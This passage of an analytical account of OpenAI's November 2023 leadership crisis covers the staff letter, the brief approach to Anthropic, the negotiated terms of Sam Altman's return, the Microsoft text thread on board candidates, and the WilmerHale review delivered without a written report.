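The times are most likely in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in November. That would put the exchange at about 6:30pm on Sunday, before the news about Shear was out. A Slack message in which Toner announced his appointment is harder to fit into this timeline. One transcription gives its time as 1:42am UTC on 20 November, which would be 5:42pm on Sunday in San Francisco, nearly an hour before Altman asked Murati for the name. The timestamp may instead be in Eastern time, which would make it 10:42pm on Sunday in San Francisco.

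The messages also help explain why the board replaced Murati after only two days. Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. As interim chief executive, she was reversing the decision that had led to her appointment. She had also refused to put her name to the board's Sunday statement, which stood by the firing as “the only path” to defend OpenAI's mission. Toner testified that Murati would not stay on as interim chief unless the board could “legitimize” its decision. According to Toner, Murati was “waiting to see which way the wind would blow” and did not realize that the board needed her support.

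This is unfair to Murati in one respect. Whatever she had told the directors about Altman beforehand, she could reasonably think that the company would not survive losing him, and she and the other executives argued this to the board directly. Sutskever testified that at one meeting executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but he thought the answer that weekend was “definitely” no. Murati texted Altman that the directors “don’t care if everyone quits” and simply didn't want his “hand on agi”. She was summarising people she disagreed with, so her wording may be harsher than theirs.

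### How the Sunday report went out of date

The Sunday report was accurate: Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not return, and the board appointed Shear. According to GDN Online's account of the report, distraught employees “streamed out” of the headquarters soon afterwards. It is less certain how many resigned. The headline of Efrati's article in The Information was that dozens of staff had “quit”, but in the first sentence he wrote only that they had announced they were quitting. Many who said so on Sunday night may never have resigned, because by the next morning they had a better way to put pressure on the board.

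Around midnight Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit at Microsoft. Hours earlier, Holmes and Clark's source had described Microsoft only as an investor in an Altman venture. The staff letter, which appeared before 7am, stated that Microsoft had assured OpenAI employees that it had positions for all of them. Business Insider's sources said these assurances were only verbal, but Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher on her podcast that day that Microsoft would “definitely have a place for all AI talent”.

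The offer made it much less risky for employees to threaten to leave. They could now expect to keep their colleagues, their boss and a salary, though they still stood to lose the tender offer. It also divided the investors' interests. If the staff moved, Microsoft would get most of what made OpenAI valuable, while venture firms such as Sequoia and Khosla Ventures would own part of a company with almost no staff. The venture firms therefore needed Altman back at OpenAI more than Microsoft did. At 9:33am on the Monday, The Information reported that investors still hoped he would return if the board resigned.

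However, Microsoft could not be sure of getting the staff. That morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because it was “very important that we don’t lose researchers to Demis or Elon”. She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company. Efrati had warned the night before that rivals, especially Google, were trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, and Murati's message shows that management shared this worry.

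Sutskever signed the letter, although he had announced the board's decision to the staff only hours earlier. He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing “either way”. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four remaining directors and could have kept Shear in place, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff. Late on Tuesday, about two days after Shear's appointment, they agreed in principle to Altman's return. Events overtook Nadella's announcement as quickly as Efrati's report, and neither Altman nor Brockman ever started work at Microsoft.

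### The approach to Anthropic

The board had considered another successor before it settled on Shear. On Monday 20 November, Palazzolo reported in The Information that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, his two-year-old company, which competed with OpenAI for customers and researchers. Her source said the approach was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei quickly declined the job because of his position at Anthropic, and it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to any serious discussion.

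Sutskever testified in his deposition that the proposal arose on the Saturday or possibly the Sunday, and certainly not on the Monday. Toner told the other directors about it on a board call. A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020. They expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, which ended the discussions. Sutskever didn't know what the obstacles were. He said the discussions lasted “extremely briefly”.

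Palazzolo was therefore right that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic, and Sutskever also remembered the proposal as including control of OpenAI. By the time she published, the proposal had already fallen through. When the deposition became public in 2025, Drew led his article in The Information with Anthropic's initial “excitement”. Sutskever did use that word, but he mentioned the practical difficulties in the same answer, so quoting it alone makes the merger sound closer to happening than he did.

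It is still unclear who made contact first. Palazzolo's source said the board approached Amodei. Sutskever said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Some summaries left out this uncertainty. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, for example, stated that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. The article also quotes her public reply, in which she called this part of his testimony false and wrote that she “wasn’t the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen”.

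Sutskever and Toner also disagree about who supported the merger. Sutskever said he was “very unhappy” about it and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as “a lot more supportive”. Toner denied that any of them had supported it. He was under oath and she was not, but he was recalling other people's attitudes two years later, while she knew her own. He had also at one point supported asking her to leave the board. A month before the firing, she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic, and he considered this close to “obviously inappropriate” for a director. Toner had an obvious reason to play down any wish to hand OpenAI to a competitor.

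The board most likely made the approach. It had just fired its chief executive and needed a replacement, and the other outlets' sources agreed with Palazzolo's. Toner's denial is compatible with this, because she did not say who had arranged the call, and another director could have done so.

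## 20 to 22 November: the terms of Altman's return and the WilmerHale review

The staff letter became public early on Monday 20 November, and people kept signing it all day, so counts of the signatures vary. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) gives about 500 at the outset, then 505 of 700 staff, then more than 700 of about 770. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, gives the highest well-sourced count, 747 of 770 (97%) by the end of Monday. Efrati's email for The Information the next day was right to put the number at “almost all of its 770 employees”.

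The employees wrote that they “may choose to resign” and join Microsoft, and in the next sentence that they would do so “imminently” unless the board met their demands. They wanted every director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, “such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd”, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman and former OpenAI director. The employees also accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed “would be consistent with the mission”. Sutskever later said under oath that Toner had made much the same remark.

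Nobody can know how many of the 747 would have left. Employees risked little by signing once Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and it was awkward to refuse when nearly all their colleagues had signed. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the directors would test the employees' willingness to quit, but they never did. Altman told staff on 29 November, in a message that OpenAI published, that “we didn't lose a single employee”. If so, the dozens who announced their departure on the Sunday night either stayed or came back.

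Sutskever signed the letter after apologising on social media, where he wrote, “I never intended to harm OpenAI” (Fortune, 2023). He was still a director, so he was calling for his own resignation as well as the other directors', although he did not say he would step down. The Financial Times' sources said staff had been pressing him all weekend to change sides. Murati signed first, according to China Entrepreneur magazine (2026), which drew on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

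The two people who had supplied most of the case against Altman both signed a letter demanding his return. They could distrust him and still think the company would collapse without him. The letter is good evidence of what the staff thought would happen to OpenAI. It is little help in judging whether Altman had been honest, because most of the staff had never seen the directors' evidence.

### What each side gave up

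Like the staff, Altman's side first demanded his reinstatement and the resignation of every director, according to sources close to OpenAI and its board cited in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023), describes the directors' position, citing one person familiar with the talks. They did not want the company to collapse or its staff to defect to Microsoft, but they refused to resign all at once, to put Altman and Brockman back on the board, or to accept new directors who might not stand up to the two men. Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's investors were exploring legal action to force the board to act.

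Efrati reported the outcome late on Tuesday, based on Murati's announcement to staff. Taylor would chair a board of three, with former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to remain. Efrati inferred that Altman would not be a director, "at least not initially". According to Swastik's summary, The Information then reported that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation into the alleged conduct behind his firing. OpenAI confirmed the new board on 29 November and said that a committee of directors would oversee an independent review.

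Casey Newton of Platformer counted three concessions that the old directors had won by holding out: D'Angelo's seat, a say in choosing the new directors, and the investigation. He thought Altman had ended up with a worse deal than he had on the day he was fired. That is formally correct, because Altman lost his vote on the board and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, kept his. But the directors gave up far more, since they reversed their decision and three of the four who had made it lost their seats.

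The report on the board seats and the investigation is evidence against the popular view that the directors had bungled everything and gained nothing. The AI critic Gary Marcus went too far when he took it, in *Massive Scoop from The Information*, as a sign that “something real happened”. An executive with nothing to hide could also accept an investigation, and might welcome one.

The investigation was also less new than the headline “Altman Agrees to Internal Investigation Upon Return to OpenAI” suggested. Shear had promised on the Monday to hire an independent investigator to produce a full report, and the Associated Press's source described the inquiry as already announced and due to continue. Altman's concession was that it would go ahead with him back in charge.

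### The text thread of 21 November

While the terms were still unsettled, Altman was texting about possible directors with three Microsoft executives: Nadella, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, the company's president. The lawyers in Musk v. Altman first released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out. An unredacted version came out in May 2026 with Nadella's testimony, and GeekWire went through the names one by one.

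Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had spent 14 years on the board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. He therefore gave Microsoft's interests as his reason for opposing candidates for a charity's board, although the objection to Greene might also have made sense for OpenAI, which competed with Google too.

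Other candidates got a better reception. Scott called Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, “great”. Smith recommended Anne Sweeney, who had run Disney's television business, and Leslie Kilgore, a former marketing chief at Netflix. Nadella proposed Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. Scott also offered himself, saying he could leave Microsoft for six months, but added that he was “not really serious”.

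Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI “doesn't blow up”, and he called the old board's handling of the firing “amateur city”. He also said that nobody had given him a specific explanation for the firing beyond the public statement.

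By the evening Altman was proposing the board that Murati would announce: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Under his proposal, he would be chief executive but not a director. Smith objected to Summers, whom he thought smart but “so mercurial” and “too risky”. Altman replied that he would “accept it”, given his conversations with Summers and the position they were in. He wrote, “it's bullshit but i want to save this,” and asked the others, “can you guys live with it?” Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

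It isn't clear whether "it" meant Summers, something Summers had asked for, or the whole arrangement. In any case, Altman did not write as if he had picked his own board. His messages fit what the Associated Press and Platformer reported at the time, that the board was a compromise, and confirm The Information's report that he was giving up his seat.

Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and the thread also shows that it largely did. None of the people the Microsoft executives recommended joined the first board, and Summers joined over Smith's objection. Taylor did not need Microsoft's backing, since the staff letter had named him and Platformer reported that the old board had talked to him about a seat before the crisis.

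Even so, Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could live with the deal before he took it, which gave them something close to a veto. Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had great influence over the nonprofit board without any formal role in it. One of them, Steven Molo, pressed Altman on this in court and said his conditions for returning included the removal of the old board and Nadella's approval of the new one. Altman later clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

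Both descriptions can be true. The directors held the legal power to the end, but by Tuesday they had few tolerable ways to use it. Altman said much the same on a podcast in 2024, in a clip that Molo played to the jury. He said the board could legally fire him, but “in practice it didn't quite work”, and he called that a governance failure.

### The review and its findings

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the investigation. Leaving D'Angelo out made sense because his vote was among the events under review. The committee interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the firm's work.

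Over the next three months the lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Their scope covered the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, as well as any issues they came across themselves. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing.
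- The board's announcement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not stem from worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast development was going, the state of the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors believed that they were easing internal management problems and did not expect to destabilise the company.
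- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They acted within their “broad discretion” to dismiss him, but his conduct “did not mandate removal”.

WilmerHale found that the directors were free to fire Altman or to keep him, and the published summary has no verdict on which choice was better. Fortune took the review to mean that the board should not have fired him, but conduct that did not mandate his removal may still have justified it.

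WilmerHale's finding about the announcement was also narrow. The directors had written that Altman was not consistently candid with them, and WilmerHale concluded that this accurately described their reasons, meaning that they were not hiding another motive. The summary does not cover whether they were right about him. Taylor was a little more generous to the old board when he spoke to reporters, saying the review had concluded that the directors “acted in good faith”, as quoted in OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). That phrase does not appear in the written summary.

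Of the explanations in the early reporting, the summary most weakens the idea that the board fired Altman for commercialising AI too fast, which some employees had inferred at the all-hands meeting. It also makes the Q* breakthrough a less likely cause, though it does not mention the model. It supports Lightcap's memo of 18 November, which ruled out nearly the same causes, but both documents came from OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The sworn accounts of Toner and McCauley are better support, because neither had any reason to help the company's case.

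The finding that key stakeholders had no advance notice fits The Information's report that Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. The summary doesn't show whether employees were arguing bitterly about safety, as Victor and his colleagues reported, because they could have done so without influencing the directors at all. It also doesn't address any of the accusations in the Sutskever memo, so a reader can't learn from it whether they were true.

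### Altman's return to the board

OpenAI announced on the same day that Altman would rejoin the board, less than four months after he had agreed to stay off it. Fortune reported that Brockman would rejoin as well, but OpenAI's statement named only Altman, and GeekWire's May 2026 list of directors still did not include Brockman. The Information was therefore correct that both men had given up their seats, and only Altman later regained his.

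Three other directors joined with him: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the text thread. Her appointment makes the Microsoft executives' suggestions look more influential than they did when the first board took office, but it doesn't prove that Nadella got her the seat, since a former head of the Gates Foundation is an obvious candidate for the board of a large charity.

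The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Both measures address problems that Toner would soon describe in public. Taylor and D'Angelo, two of the three men who took over in November 2023, were still directors in May 2026. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reports that Summers resigned in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

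### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley answered the review in a May 2024 Economist article. Their experience at OpenAI had persuaded them that “self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives”, as quoted by Transformer. They wanted governments to regulate AI companies, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). In the same week, Toner made detailed allegations against Altman on a podcast, including that executives had accused him to the board of “psychological abuse”.

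Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist within days. They rejected the claim that worries about AI safety had made replacing Altman necessary, and cited the causes WilmerHale had ruled out, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also called Altman "highly forthcoming", a phrase that Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) put in its headline.

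Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accused them of attacking a straw man, because the old board's complaint was about candour and it had never said that it acted because of an immediate safety problem. He was right, and the wording of WilmerHale's finding strengthens his point. The finding covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, while Toner's complaint was about what Altman told the board.

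Taylor and Summers had some reason to discuss safety, since Toner had just accused Altman of giving the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But showing that the directors had no quarrel with the safety of the products did not rebut her accusation. Taylor and Summers also praised Altman's openness, but that doesn't settle the matter, because they could vouch only for how he had treated them since his return. He had just lost his job over a lack of candour and had good reason to be careful.

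### A review without a written report

News outlets assumed in March 2024 that WilmerHale had written a report and that OpenAI was keeping it private. OODAloop, for instance, wrote that the lawyers had submitted "their report". In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no written report existed and that the lawyers had delivered their findings orally. OpenAI's summary is consistent with this, since it mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times".

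In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that WilmerHale's investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had led to published reports hundreds of pages long. After the OpenAI review, the public got a press release of about 800 words. Farrow said that many legal experts found the lack of a written report extraordinary and that it shocked many people inside OpenAI. The press release also fell short of the full report that Shear had promised.

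*OpenAI #16*, a newsletter commentary on the New Yorker article, makes a harsher charge about the inquiry's scope. It calls the inquiry "mostly fake" and says it looked only for specific crimes, so that the company could clear Altman and get back to normal. This is a hostile summary of someone else's reporting, and it is hard to reconcile with the broad scope that OpenAI described. But the lawyers may have read widely and reported back on much less, and outsiders can't tell without a written report.

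The overseers' independence is also in dispute. Farrow described Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman had helped to install. The text thread partly supports this. Altman proposed both men to the Microsoft executives, and in his message of 29 November he thanked them for putting “their lives on hold” during the crisis. But he seems to have accepted Summers only under pressure, and the outgoing directors had a say in the choice. It would be fairer to call the two men acceptable to both sides.

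In defence of the review, OpenAI's committee said that it had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive inquiry, and that many employees and former directors had cooperated. The review involved dozens of interviews and 30,000 documents, which suggests that it was not a sham. A company can also have an innocent reason to keep findings off paper, because opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand whatever is written down. But this also keeps the findings from people with a fair claim to know them. Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI went public, its shareholders could use Delaware law to ask for documents about the review, and there would be no report to give them.

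The lack of a report matters most for the directors who joined later, because they have to supervise Altman. He told The New Yorker that he believed all of these directors had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this “an absolute, outright lie”, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. OpenAI's March 2024 statement doesn't resolve the conflict, because it describes only the committee of Taylor and Summers as expressing confidence in Altman “with knowledge of the review's findings”. Some board members told The New Yorker that the continuing doubts could create “a need for another investigation”.
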